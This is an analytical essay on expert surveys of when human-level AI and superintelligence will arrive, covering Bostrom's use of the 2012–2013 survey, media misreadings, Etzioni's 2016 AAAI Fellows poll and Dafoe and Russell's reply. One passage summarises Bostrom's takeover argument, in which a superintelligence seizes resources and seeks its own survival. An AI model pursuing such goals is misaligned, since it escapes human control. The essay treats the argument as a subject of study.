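Bostrom concluded that the surveys "do not let us draw any strong conclusion", because of small samples, selection bias and, above all, the unreliability of subjective opinions. He drew only the weak conclusion that it might be reasonable, at least without better data, to believe that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He added that HLMI might lead to superintelligence fairly soon afterwards, that the results could range from extremely good to as bad as human extinction, and that the topic at the very least deserved a closer look.

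Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quoted this conclusion almost in full and called the discussion of expert opinion notably clear and level-headed. Müller and Bostrom thank him for detailed comments on drafts of their paper, so he was not a complete outsider. But the praise is deserved, because the conclusion would still hold if the medians were several decades too early, as long as there was still a real chance of HLMI by 2050.

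### What the book would lose without the survey

Etzioni later treated the survey as the main evidence in *Superintelligence*. In the preface, however, Bostrom says it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough in AI is close or that anyone can predict precisely when one will happen. He thought a breakthrough was somewhat likely this century. Most of the book is about what would happen afterwards.

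The book's case that superintelligence is dangerous does not depend on the survey's dates, because its premises, if true, apply equally to a machine built in 2040 or 2140. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets out premises for the claim that an explosion of machine intelligence could plausibly end in catastrophe by default. They include that a superintelligence could gain control of any resources on Earth, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

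Critics of the argument have mostly attacked other parts of it. Brundage cites Robin Hanson, who doubts that one project could outpace the rest of the world, because innovation is spread across many places. Katja Grace found little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly speeds up its progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might keep machine intelligence from far exceeding ours. A survey of opinion cannot settle these disputes, but the answers to its closest question slightly favour the critics. The median probability given for superintelligence within two years of HLMI was 10% for the whole sample and 5% for TOP100.

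The dates matter more to the claim that people should work on the problem now. Bostrom called reducing this risk the essential task of our age, which would make little sense if nobody could build such a machine for 500 years. In a passage on whether making people more intelligent would help, he said that the time left before an intelligence explosion may not matter much in itself, and that progress on controlling the machine and the skill available when it arrived might matter more. But a few pages later he wrote that faster computer hardware was probably bad, partly because it would leave less time for that work.

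If learning to control a superintelligence took 40 years, researchers in 2014 who knew that HLMI would arrive in 2150 could have waited until 2110 to start. But with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2040, they would already have been too late to be sure of finishing in time. The case for starting early therefore depends much more on whether HLMI might arrive early than on the median date. Bostrom wrote that the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small.

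The book would thus lose fairly little without the survey. Bostrom would still have his case for danger and his discussion of several routes to superintelligence, but less reason to say that AI researchers expected HLMI this century. Much later forecasts would have weakened the book more than having no survey. If the top-cited authors had given a median of 2500, Bostrom could hardly have written that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century without explaining why they were wrong.

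### The paper's stronger ending

Müller and Bostrom ended their paper much more firmly than Bostrom had ended his chapter section, although both used the same answers.

| | Bostrom's book | Müller and Bostrom's paper |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | A fairly sizeable chance by mid-century | Probably by 2040–50, very likely by 2075 |
| Superintelligence | Might perhaps follow fairly soon | Follows in 2 years (10%) to 30 years (75%) |
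| Effect on humanity | Could be extremely good or as bad as extinction | 31% chance of "bad" or "extremely bad" |
| What to do | Take a closer look | Do research "before it is too late" |

The two texts differ partly because the paper reports what the experts believe, while the book says what it may be reasonable for readers to believe. Müller and Bostrom also warned that they did not aim to produce well-founded predictions.

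The paper also uses the experts' beliefs as a reason to act, so it relies on the survey far more than *Superintelligence* does. If the respondents were unrepresentative or poor forecasters, that argument is much weaker, and Müller and Bostrom have to rely on their more modest argument, which does not use the survey. The book's argument is better suited to evidence of this quality.

### Probabilities reported as shares of experts

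Outside the book, the most common mistake was to report a probability as a percentage of researchers. In *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of the book for *Reason*, the magazine's science correspondent Ronald Bailey wrote that about 10% of AI researchers expected human-level machine intelligence within ten years, 50% by mid-century and nearly all by the century's end.

Bailey seems to have taken these figures from the 10%, 50% and 90% years. The survey actually found that about half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, which can be very different from the share who expected HLMI by then. If all 170 respondents had given 2022 as the 10% year and 2040 as the 50% year, the medians would have been the same, but nobody would have expected HLMI by 2022.

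Bailey's figure can be defended as roughly right by accident. Müller and Bostrom's graph of the answers shows that about one respondent in ten thought HLMI at least 50% likely by around 2020, and that about one in ten thought it 90% likely by around 2030. So about a tenth of them probably did think HLMI was more likely than not to arrive by the mid-2020s.

The defence also works for Bailey's second figure, which is if anything too low, since half of the respondents gave HLMI at least a 50% chance by 2040. "Nearly all" is harder to defend. It may be true of those who thought HLMI more likely than not by 2100, but it is false of those who were 90% sure, because one response in six said that HLMI would never be that likely. Bailey's numbers came out well because the respondents' disagreement with one another happened to be about as wide as a typical respondent's own uncertainty, and his method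 would give wrong answers for surveys where the two differ.

The risk figures were misreported in the same way. Respondents gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 18%, which the security company Sophos reported under the headline *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an existential threat* (2015). Neither this average nor the 31% for all bad outcomes shows how many respondents expected such an outcome.

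The headline is also vague about what those experts believed. If a "threat" means any chance of catastrophe above zero, one in five is close to the minimum, because an average of 18% requires at least 18% of respondents to have answered above zero. The true share was probably much higher. The headline could therefore overstate how many experts expected a catastrophe and understate how many thought one possible.

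Scott Alexander, a careful writer, made this kind of mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. He wrote that Müller and Bostrom had surveyed 550 people, which is the number they invited. He also wrote that Grace and her colleagues had surveyed 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". But 1,634 was the number contacted, and 5% was the median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. Alexander did report the groups' estimates of catastrophe separately, at about 20% for people in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields and about 7% for ordinary technical researchers, which is more informative than the single figure of 18%.

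### Copied rows and chosen groups

The wrong medians for TOP100 in AI Impacts' summaries go back at least to September 2014. The notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, which covered these pages of the book, listed the pooled medians as those of the top-cited authors. In Bostrom's table, the TOP100 row is directly above the combined row, so somebody may have copied the line below. AI Impacts published the same three dates in January 2015. Its founder, Grace, also wrote for the reading group, so the mistake probably passed from one list to the other.

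The error does not affect AI Impacts' main summary, which gave a range of 2035 to 2050 for the median 50% years, because the correct figure of 2050 also falls within that range. It matters more to anyone checking whether AGI enthusiasts made the survey's dates too early, because the table gives both the AGI group and the top-cited authors a median of 2040, which hides the ten-year gap between them.

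AI Impacts also counted the four groups as four of the seven surveys behind that range. But all four groups answered the same form for the same two researchers, so any effect of the wording would appear in all of them. Bostrom had encouraged treating the groups as separate surveys by calling the polls "a series of recent surveys". The NZ Herald followed him, printing the combined results of "four surveys". The newspaper presented them as the AI research community's best predictions, although Müller and Bostrom had specifically declined to describe them that way.

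*Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of *Superintelligence*, used the numbers more cautiously. It said that most experts expected strong machine intelligence before the end of the century, which fits the results, and that the book is about what comes after. The survey had asked respondents to assume only that no major disruption would interrupt science. Müller and Bostrom's abstract leaves this condition out, while the review included it but changed it to "assuming current trends continue". A respondent could accept the survey's condition and still expect current trends to slow down.

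In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the results as a survey of the world's top-cited living AI scientists and avoided the pooled figures. He reported that these scientists gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8% and rated "on balance good" the most likely outcome, at 40%. The combined sample's 18% for existential catastrophe would have better supported his argument that AI was an existential threat worth addressing.

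The article still leaves out that only 29 of the hundred authors answered. It also says that AI scientists expect superintelligence within a few decades of HLMI, when their median estimate was a 50% chance within thirty years. Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. He said they wanted research to begin because making such machines safe would probably take several decades of work and coordination, so his case did not rest on the dates.

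### The 2025 posting

In August 2025 the paper appeared on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, nine years after it was published as a book chapter and more than twelve years after the last group received its invitations. Readers who go by the posting date could mistake it for a new survey and think the median of 2040 was forecast 15 years ahead rather than 27.

The posted copy does give the original publication details at the top, and the form in its appendix is dated September 2012. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, which would make little sense as a forecast made in 2025.

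## The 2016 survey of AAAI Fellows and the argument over it

In early 2016 Bostrom gave a talk on superintelligence at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix. The AI researcher Vincent Conitzer wrote in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that no speaker at these conferences had been so controversial in recent memory. Most of the audience were computer scientists. Some of them complained on social media that speaking there gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve, and others called for open-mindedness without endorsing his ideas. Conitzer assumed that most people had shrugged and gone back to their research.

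On a panel after the talk, Etzioni remarked that it had been blissfully devoid of data. This got supportive laughs, though he quickly acknowledged that the lack of data was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion of the kind Bostrom described would happen, and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by thinking only of ways to abuse it.

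Conitzer traced this reaction to the field's history. AI researchers had lost funding and respect when their early promises failed, and they had learned to avoid anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype. They also thought AI still lacked quite a few of the components needed for anything like Bostrom's superintelligence to emerge. Etzioni's colleagues liked his joke because it applied a standard they already held, and within weeks he was collecting data himself.

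### One question for 193 Fellows

In early March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for significant contributions, usually sustained over at least ten years. Etzioni published the results that September in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, reporting that 80 Fellows (41%) answered within about a week. The survey consisted of a definition of superintelligence and one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

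| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni gave only percentages, but the number of respondents in each category can be calculated exactly because there were 80 replies. AI Impacts thinks that respondents chose one of the four categories, though they may have entered numbers that Etzioni grouped afterwards. Russell described his own answer as "more than 25 years", which suggests that they chose a category.

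Etzioni credited the definition to Bostrom's book, but its wording comes from the older essay. It requires a machine to far outdo the best people in fields that include scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Müller and Bostrom had asked only about machines that greatly surpass people in most professions. Someone who expected machines to outdo every engineer and accountant but doubted that a machine would ever be wise might well have chosen "never" in Etzioni's survey.

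Etzioni also named Bostrom in the question, weeks after the talk in Phoenix, so a Fellow who had disliked the talk knew whose idea he was judging. One of the comments Etzioni published was about Bostrom himself and gave no view on the date. Müller and Bostrom had created a similar problem, probably in the opposite direction, by telling people that their answers would go into a book about dangers.

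The survey lost the most information by having each Fellow choose a single answer without giving a probability. Suppose a Fellow thought superintelligence had a 5% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 30% chance in the 15 years after that, a 45% chance later and a 20% chance of never arriving. She would presumably choose "more than 25 years", even though she saw a 35% chance of superintelligence by 2041.

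The answers in the four categories are consistent with a wide range of probabilities. If each Fellow chose the period in which superintelligence would first become more likely than not, the six who chose 10 to 25 years gave it at least a 50% chance by 2041, and the other 74 gave it less than 50%. The average probability across all 80 Fellows could then be anywhere from 4% to 54%. Etzioni summarised the same answers by saying that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

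### Etzioni's case

Etzioni wrote that surveys have limited scientific value and are notoriously sensitive to how questions are phrased and how respondents are selected. But Bostrom had used surveys as his data on when human-level AI would arrive, so Etzioni thought it fair to answer him with a better one. This argument works even for someone who distrusts all such polls, because if opinion counts as evidence, the opinion of the field's recognised leaders should count for more than that of people who happened to attend a particular conference.

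His sample had advantages. The Fellows were a group that predated the dispute and that neither side had assembled. Eighty of them responded, compared with 29 of the top-cited authors, and their response rate was higher. Leading researchers clearly took part, since the 44 respondents who chose to sign their names included Geoff Hinton, Ed Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

The main result is also very hard to explain away by non-response bias. For a majority of all 193 Fellows to expect superintelligence within 25 years, 97 would have to hold that view. Only six respondents did, so 91 of the 113 Fellows who did not respond would have to hold it too. Fellows who expected superintelligence soon would then have been about one-twelfth as likely to respond as their colleagues. By contrast, a bias of only 10% is enough to overturn the corresponding claim about the TOP100 group, that most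 of them thought HLMI at least as likely as not by 2050.

Etzioni also pointed to the limits of AI programs at the time. They had beaten people at chess and Go, but they could not score above 60% on eighth-grade science tests or above 48% on a test of the meaning of simple sentences. His own institute had set the science challenge. According to the news site Inverse, the challenge offered a $50,000 award, about 8,000 teams competed, and the 60% ceiling applied only to multiple-choice questions. Etzioni conceded that nobody could extrapolate a date from such scores, because there was no quantitative measure of how close AI was to human-level intelligence. Few people on either side would have disputed that the programs of 2016 were weak at school science.

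Etzioni's criticism of Bostrom's samples was less careful. He named two of the four groups, the participants in the Thessaloniki conference and the members of the Greek association, and complained that Bostrom had not accounted for relying on data collected in Greece. But the conference participants had only met in Greece. They answered online more than a year later and were not necessarily Greek. Only the association's 26 replies came from a specifically Greek sample.

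These two groups did not make the dates early, either. Without them, the pooled median for HLMI would still be 2040. A combined median always lies between the medians of its parts. The two groups Etzioni named had medians of 2048 and 2050, so the other two together must have had a median no later than 2040 for the median of all four to be 2040. Their combined median also cannot be earlier than 2040, because the AGI group's median was 2040 and the TOP100 group's was 2050.

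The AGI group, which supplied 42% of the responses, was the one that brought the date forward, but Etzioni did not mention it. Scott Alexander's complaint about futurist conferences, made on Slate Star Codex the following year, was more accurate. Etzioni also left out TOP100, the group most like the one he surveyed. His readers could easily have concluded that Bostrom had asked only philosophers and Greek researchers, and that nobody before Etzioni had asked the leading figures in AI.

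### What the book disclosed

Etzioni complained in a parenthesis that Bostrom "does not provide response rates or the phrasing of questions". The complaint about phrasing is mostly wrong for the question about when HLMI will arrive. On the page where Bostrom gives the estimated dates, he quotes the full definition of HLMI, names the three probability levels, and quotes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so a reader can reconstruct the question almost exactly.

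The charge is fairer for the survey's other questions. Bostrom wrote that the survey had asked how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence, and readers could not tell from that passage that respondents had assessed something easier to achieve. Etzioni did not raise this example, though it would have supported his case better than the one he implied.

The main text of Bostrom's book has no response rates, but the endnote to the table of dates almost certainly does. AI Impacts credited the book for its copy of the table and added a response rate for each group. It gave the Thessaloniki group a rate of 43%, but 43 is the number of people who answered, out of 88, and the correct rate is 49%. This mistake is easy to make when copying from a note that gives only "43 out of 88", and very unlikely when copying from the paper, which prints the percentage beside the count. Etzioni was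 therefore probably wrong about the book as a whole, but right about the main text, which is the part most people read.

### The reply

Dafoe and Russell wrote that the book was influential because it explained why superintelligent AI might do great harm and why people should start work on the problem well in advance. They said Etzioni had missed this, and accused him of attacking Bostrom personally under the pretext of disputing a survey.

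Dafoe and Russell first pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI is a threat to humanity. According to the subtitle of his article, if you ask the people who should really know, few of them believe it is. Müller and Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited authors a similar question.

This objection refutes the headline but applies less to Etzioni's article itself, which concludes only that the available data do not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon. The article also lists the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI. The magazine later ran it under a milder title, which AI Impacts recorded in 2019 as *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*. The new title has the same problem, because it still attributes an opinion about the threat to the experts.

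The 20 Fellows who chose "never" presumably did not fear superintelligence, since they thought it would not exist. The other 60 might or might not have feared it, so the share of respondents who saw it as a threat could have been anything from none to three-quarters, not necessarily "few".

Dafoe and Russell next objected that a distant danger is still a danger. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also disregard climate change and scold anyone who warns about it. Muehlhauser had made the same comparison in his World Economic Forum article two years earlier. Etzioni did seem to draw the inference they criticised. In *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a Scientific American interview from the month after his article appeared, he said that AI had a long way to go before people could or should worry about turning the world over to machines.

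Dafoe and Russell's comparison with climate change shows that distance alone is no reason to ignore a risk, but not that the two risks are equally well supported. Conitzer had already noted that scientists can make reasonable predictions about global warming or asteroid strikes over such periods, while predicting AI to the end of the century seems humanly impossible. The comparison still answers Etzioni's argument, which used the 25-year horizon as a reason to dismiss the worry, but it would not answer someone who dismissed the worry for lack of evidence.

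Etzioni's phrase about the foreseeable horizon may have meant that nobody can see further than 25 years ahead. If so, he and Bostrom agreed about the facts more than either side noticed, since Bostrom also denied that anyone could date the breakthrough with precision. Their disagreement would have been about what to do when nobody knows when it will come. Vardi's remark in Phoenix suggests waiting until the technology takes shape. Conitzer thought Vardi's point was excellent but did not conclude that we should wait. If progress in AI will be surprising, some present fears will turn out to be unfounded, but there must also be risks that nobody has noticed yet.

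Russell then used himself as a counterexample. He had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had counted a man who publicly warned about superintelligent AI among the 92.5% who supposedly showed that there was little to fear. Bostrom would presumably have fallen into the same group, because he thought even the dates in the 2012–2013 survey gave too little weight to late arrival. Russell's case proves that the answer does not imply a lack of concern, but it does not show how many of the other 53 Fellows who gave that answer agreed with him. At least one plainly did not share his outlook and commented that superintelligence was most likely centuries away, "but not never".

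Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as well have chosen the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The arithmetic is right, since 60 of the 80 respondents chose a period rather than "never". But "inevitable" is wrong for the same reason that Etzioni's headline was. A Fellow who thought superintelligence 60% likely to arrive eventually would have chosen a period without believing it inevitable. The headline makes a good point as parody, but the survey does not support it as a finding.

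They also rejected Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions often leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They pointed out that Bostrom's book describes an immensely good future if people succeed in controlling superintelligence, and argued that engineers who study the risk of a meltdown are not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity. They could have answered more simply by citing the 2012–2013 survey, in which the top-cited authors gave good outcomes a 60% chance.

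Dafoe and Russell's last historical example concerned the word "never". On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the prospect of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a reason to doubt the 20 Fellows who ruled out superintelligence, but also a reason to doubt eminent scientists in general about the future of their own field, including the most-cited AI researchers whose opinions Dafoe and Russell were relying on.

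### The count of worried authors

To show what experts did think about the threat, Dafoe and Russell reported a new figure from the TOP100 group. They wrote that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

Dafoe and Russell's count is more informative than anything Müller and Bostrom had published on the question, because they gave only averages. The TOP100 group's average for the two bad outcomes together was 21%, which could have come from very few worried people. If three of the 29 had been certain of a bad outcome and the other 26 had all said 14%, the average would have been about 23%, but only three people would have reached Dafoe and Russell's threshold. The count rules this out and shows that concern was widespread among those who answered.

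Checking the count requires the individual answers, which PT-AI's results page does not include. A third survey gives some reason to believe the count. In 2016 Dafoe was working with AI Impacts on its larger poll of machine learning researchers, which asked a very similar question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median estimates of a 10% chance of a bad outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Medians do not strictly add up, but a typical researcher in that sample seems to have put the combined chance near 15% as well.

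The figure still needs several qualifications that Dafoe and Russell left out. "More than half" of 29 people may be as few as 15. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers and gave the result for "the respondents", but did not mention that 71 of the 100 had not replied. Etzioni had complained about this kind of omission.

They also did not explain why they chose 15% as the threshold for a substantial chance. At 10%, the share of worried authors would have been at least as large, and at 25% it might have been well under half. Without the rest of the distribution, readers cannot tell whether the result depends on the choice of threshold.

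A bigger problem is that the count combines a mild outcome with a terrible one. The TOP100 group gave "on balance bad" an average of 13% and existential catastrophe 8%, so most of the probability it gave to bad outcomes went to the milder one. Dafoe and Russell's majority would include a professor who saw a 15% chance that machines would leave many people out of work and no chance of extinction. The count is therefore much better evidence that experts were worried than that they were worried about extinction or a similar catastrophe, as the title of Dafoe and Russell's reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, claims.

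Subject to these limits, the figure refutes the subtitle of Etzioni's article, at least as a statement about the researchers who answered in 2013. More than half of a group of prominent AI researchers saw a chance of harm that most people would take seriously in any other technology.

### Whether the two surveys agree

Dafoe and Russell's boldest claim was that Etzioni's results were "entirely consistent" with the ones Bostrom cited. This is not easy to test because the two surveys overlap so little.

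| | TOP100, 2013 | Whole sample, 2012–2013 | AAAI Fellows, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 100 | 549 | 193 |
| Answered | 29 | 170 | 80 |
| Response rate | 29% | 31% | 41% |
| Event to be dated | HLMI | HLMI | Superintelligence |
| Form of answer | Year for each of three probabilities | Year for each of three probabilities | One of four periods |
| Main result | 50% chance by 2050 | 50% chance by 2040 | 67.5% chose more than 25 years |
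| "Never" | Not published separately | 4.1% at 50%, 16.5% at 90% | 25% |
| Bad outcomes, average probability | 21% | 31% | Not asked |

Etzioni asked his question in March 2016, so "more than 25 years" meant after March 2041. The TOP100 group's median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, so at least half of the group's dated answers were 2050 or later. Superintelligence cannot come before machines that match a typical worker, so nearly all people with these views would have chosen "more than 25 years" or "never". The earlier answers would therefore lead one to expect the Fellows' majority for "more than 25 years".

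Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of Bostrom's respondents had given dates more than 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level machines. This is slightly too broad. It is true of the TOP100 group whether one counts from 2013 or from 2016, when Etzioni ran his survey. The median for the whole sample was 2040, which was 27 years away in 2013 but only 24 years away in 2016, so the claim is true of that sample only when counted from 2013.

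Including the wait between HLMI and superintelligence makes the claim much stronger. Suppose a respondent's answers all equalled the TOP100 medians, and her probabilities rose steadily between the points she gave. She would see about a 36% chance of HLMI by the March 2041 cut-off. But she would give superintelligence only a 5% chance of following within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within thirty, so her chance of superintelligence by the cut-off would be about 8%.

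The same calculation gives about 20% for someone matching the medians of the AGI group, the survey's most optimistic, so even that person would have put superintelligence more than 25 years away. If Etzioni had sent his question to the AGI conference attendees, whose enthusiasm critics blamed for Bostrom's early dates, most of them might have given the same answer as the AAAI Fellows.

Etzioni's survey therefore could not provide the more accurate assessment he said he would get. He quoted Bostrom's dates for human-level AI but asked about a later and harder event, which hardly anyone in the earlier survey would have expected within 25 years. A Fellow who accepted 2040 for HLMI and a Fellow who thought that date absurd would both have chosen "more than 25 years".

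This helps Dafoe and Russell less than it might seem. If the Fellows' answers are compatible with almost any opinion about HLMI, including that it would arrive in 2045 or in 2145, then the agreement between the surveys is no evidence that 2040 or 2050 was a representative estimate. The surveys are "consistent" only in the weak sense that their answers do not contradict each other.

Etzioni's suspicion that Bostrom's dates were too early for mainstream researchers was still reasonable, and other surveys tested it better than his did. Walsh thought Etzioni had wanted to test much the same hypothesis as his own, and the AI experts Walsh surveyed gave a median date of 2061 for HLMI, later than both of Bostrom's figures. The machine learning researchers surveyed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave about the same year for a harder milestone. Etzioni's four categories would not have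 shown either result.

### The Fellows who said "never"

The surveys look most different in their "never" answers. A quarter of the Fellows said that superintelligence would never exist. Müller and Bostrom reported that 4.1% of their whole 2012–2013 sample ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI and 16.5% ticked it for a 90% chance.

The 4.1% is the better comparison. A Fellow who chose "never" over Etzioni's three time periods presumably thought superintelligence would probably never arrive. The closest counterpart is someone who thought HLMI would never reach a 50% chance. Someone could answer "never" at 90% with much less doubt, and a Fellow with that little doubt about superintelligence would probably have chosen one of the time periods.

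With samples of this size, whether there is a difference to explain depends on which figures are compared. If the Fellows and the earlier respondents had held identical views, a gap as large as that between 25% and 16.5% would turn up by chance about one time in nine. The gap between 25% and 4.1% (20 of 80 people against 7 of 170) is far too large to attribute to chance.

The Fellows may also have been more sceptical than the top-cited authors in particular, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures because Müller and Bostrom did not report "never" answers by group. If all seven "never" answers at the 50% level came from TOP100, the share in that group would be 24%, almost the same as among the Fellows. That is an extreme assumption, and the published means for the 90% year suggest that the "never" answers at the 90% level came mostly from the Thessaloniki and Greek groups.

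One innocent explanation is that superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI. Someone could expect machines to do most jobs as well as a typical person and still think they would never far exceed the best human minds in practically every field. Many respondents to the earlier survey could have held this view. The typical top-cited author gave only an even chance of much more capable machines within thirty years of HLMI, and Müller and Bostrom did not ask about later years, so some of the remaining probability may have stood for "later" and some for "never".

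At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, 41% of those polled said that a machine would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, a harder target than HLMI. The 25% share of "never" answers for superintelligence, defined to include wisdom and social skills, is consistent with that result.

The difference in wording could explain the gap, but neither survey shows that it does. Dafoe and Russell therefore had no basis for calling the results "entirely consistent" on this point. The Fellows' "never" answers may be the one part of Etzioni's results that Bostrom's data did not predict, and Dafoe and Russell mention them only indirectly, in a mock headline about the other 75%.

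Walsh called the surveys difficult to compare, but noted that the answers look similar if one equates Etzioni's question with the earlier question about a 90% chance of HLMI. The figures fit fairly well, since the pooled median for the earlier question was 2075, well after 2041, and 16.5% had ticked "never". But the match assumes that the Fellows took "when will we achieve" to mean "when will it be nearly certain", and that it makes no difference whether the question is about superintelligence or HLMI. Nobody has evidence for the first assumption, and the second is hard to believe given how uncertain the top-cited authors were about the step from HLMI to superintelligence. Walsh himself thought that little followed from the comparison, because Etzioni's question was ambiguous and its answer categories were so broad.

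### What the reply left unanswered

Dafoe and Russell defended the TOP100 group of top-cited authors and said nothing about the other three groups. Etzioni had objected to the combined figures of 2022, 2040 and 2075, which Bostrom gave in his text and newspapers repeated. Dafoe and Russell may have thought the pooled sample indefensible, or not worth the space in a short reply. Either way, Etzioni's objection to mixing conference participants with eminent researchers stood, even though he had picked the wrong groups as examples.

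They did not address response rates either. Etzioni's survey had a response rate of 41%, against 29% for the TOP100 group, and nearly three times as many answers. Dafoe and Russell called his survey instrument inferior to Bostrom's. They were right about the question, but his sample was arguably better. The best survey would have put Müller and Bostrom's questions to Etzioni's Fellows. Nobody did this, although it would have cost no more than his survey.

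Dafoe and Russell did not address the charge that the book concealed the survey's wording. It was the easiest charge to rebut, because Bostrom quotes the definition and the main assumption beside the results.

Etzioni's complaint in Phoenix that Bostrom had no data remained. In his article he contrasted philosophy, an arena for conceptual arguments, with risk assessment, which he called a data-driven statistical exercise. Dafoe and Russell answered that the book's argument does not depend on predicted dates. This is correct, and it removes the survey from the dispute, but it does not supply any data. They made a conceptual argument of the kind Etzioni distrusted, that the danger lies in deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, and they credited Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

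Whether this counts against Bostrom depends on whether anyone could have had such data in 2016. Actuaries can estimate the risk of house fires because houses burn down every year, but there is no record of superintelligent machines. Etzioni had acknowledged on the panel that the lack of data was inherent in the problem. If researchers had to wait for statistics, their first useful observation might be the disaster. But Dietterich's request for experiments was more modest than a demand for actuarial tables, and neither Bostrom's survey nor Etzioni's met it, because asking 80 or 170 people when superintelligence will arrive only produces data about what those people believe.

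### Etzioni's response

Etzioni had published three of the Fellows' comments. In one, an anonymous Fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" whose institute existed to find existential threats, and likened him to Donald Trump, who was then running for president. Etzioni had chosen to print the remark, so Dafoe and Russell had good grounds to complain about personal attacks.

Etzioni replied to Dafoe and Russell on 2 November 2016. He said he was delighted that they seemed to agree on three critical matters, the first being that everyone should refrain from personal attacks. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump, said he had not meant to endorse it, and reported that he had already apologised to Bostrom by email and that Bostrom had graciously accepted.

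The second was that scientists need to assess statements about the risk of AI based on data. Etzioni called this the key point of his article, which he said had offered unique data on the topic. Nobody else had asked the AAAI Fellows about superintelligence, but his survey asked when it would arrive, and Dafoe and Russell's main objection had been that he had not asked about risk at all. He did not reply to that objection, to Russell's account of his own answer, or to the count of worried authors.

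The third was that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. Etzioni had opened his original article with alarming headlines from *The Guardian* and *Newsweek*, and such coverage seems to have troubled him most. He now wrote that the White House's report on AI, published a few weeks earlier, had partly allayed this concern. He said that he and his critics still disagreed about much of the detail.

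## How much the answers are worth as forecasts

Even a representative survey of AI researchers would be a poor guide to the future if AI researchers are poor forecasters. Someone can be good at building AI systems and still have little idea when AI will do most jobs. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to rate their own expertise on the survey's questions, but had no record of their past predictions to check the ratings against.

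### Whether AI researchers are the right people to ask

According to Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, predicting when AI will arrive is close to the worst kind of task for an expert. Armstrong had himself contributed to Müller and Bostrom's survey, making most of its graphs. He and his co-authors drew on earlier research which found that the quality of an expert's judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and can break it into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day, but an AI researcher who predicted in 1985 that human-level AI would exist by 2010 had to wait 25 years to find out. Of the ten conditions for good judgement that they list, predictions of AI dates clearly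 meet only one, the expectation of some errors.

Past predictions of AI have a poor record. Armstrong and colleagues looked at 95 dated predictions from 1950 to 2012. The predicted years up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made them. The survey's pooled median of 2040 was 27 years ahead in 2013, just outside that range.

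They also reported, on doubtful evidence, that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, which would be more damaging to the survey if true. AI Impacts has published a note on an error in the 2012 paper behind these figures, and in July 2016 Muehlhauser removed a phrase about experts and novices from his review.

HLMI is also hard to forecast because it may need new ideas as well as hard work. Armstrong and colleagues call these insight and grind. People can often predict how long grind will take, much as a project manager can estimate when a bridge will be finished. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had by then failed to prove for more than 150 years. If HLMI needed a few discoveries of that kind, nobody in 2013 could have reliably predicted when it would arrive, however much they knew about AI.

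Experts have also been badly wrong. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference knew as much about computing as anyone alive, and they expected significant progress in a single summer on problems that took decades. Hubert Dreyfus, who later refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's form, had no background in AI, but he correctly predicted in 1965 that the field's early optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues found his criticisms astonishingly prescient. His success is weaker evidence for trusting outsiders than it seems, because people remember him partly for having been right and have forgotten most of the outsiders who were wrong.

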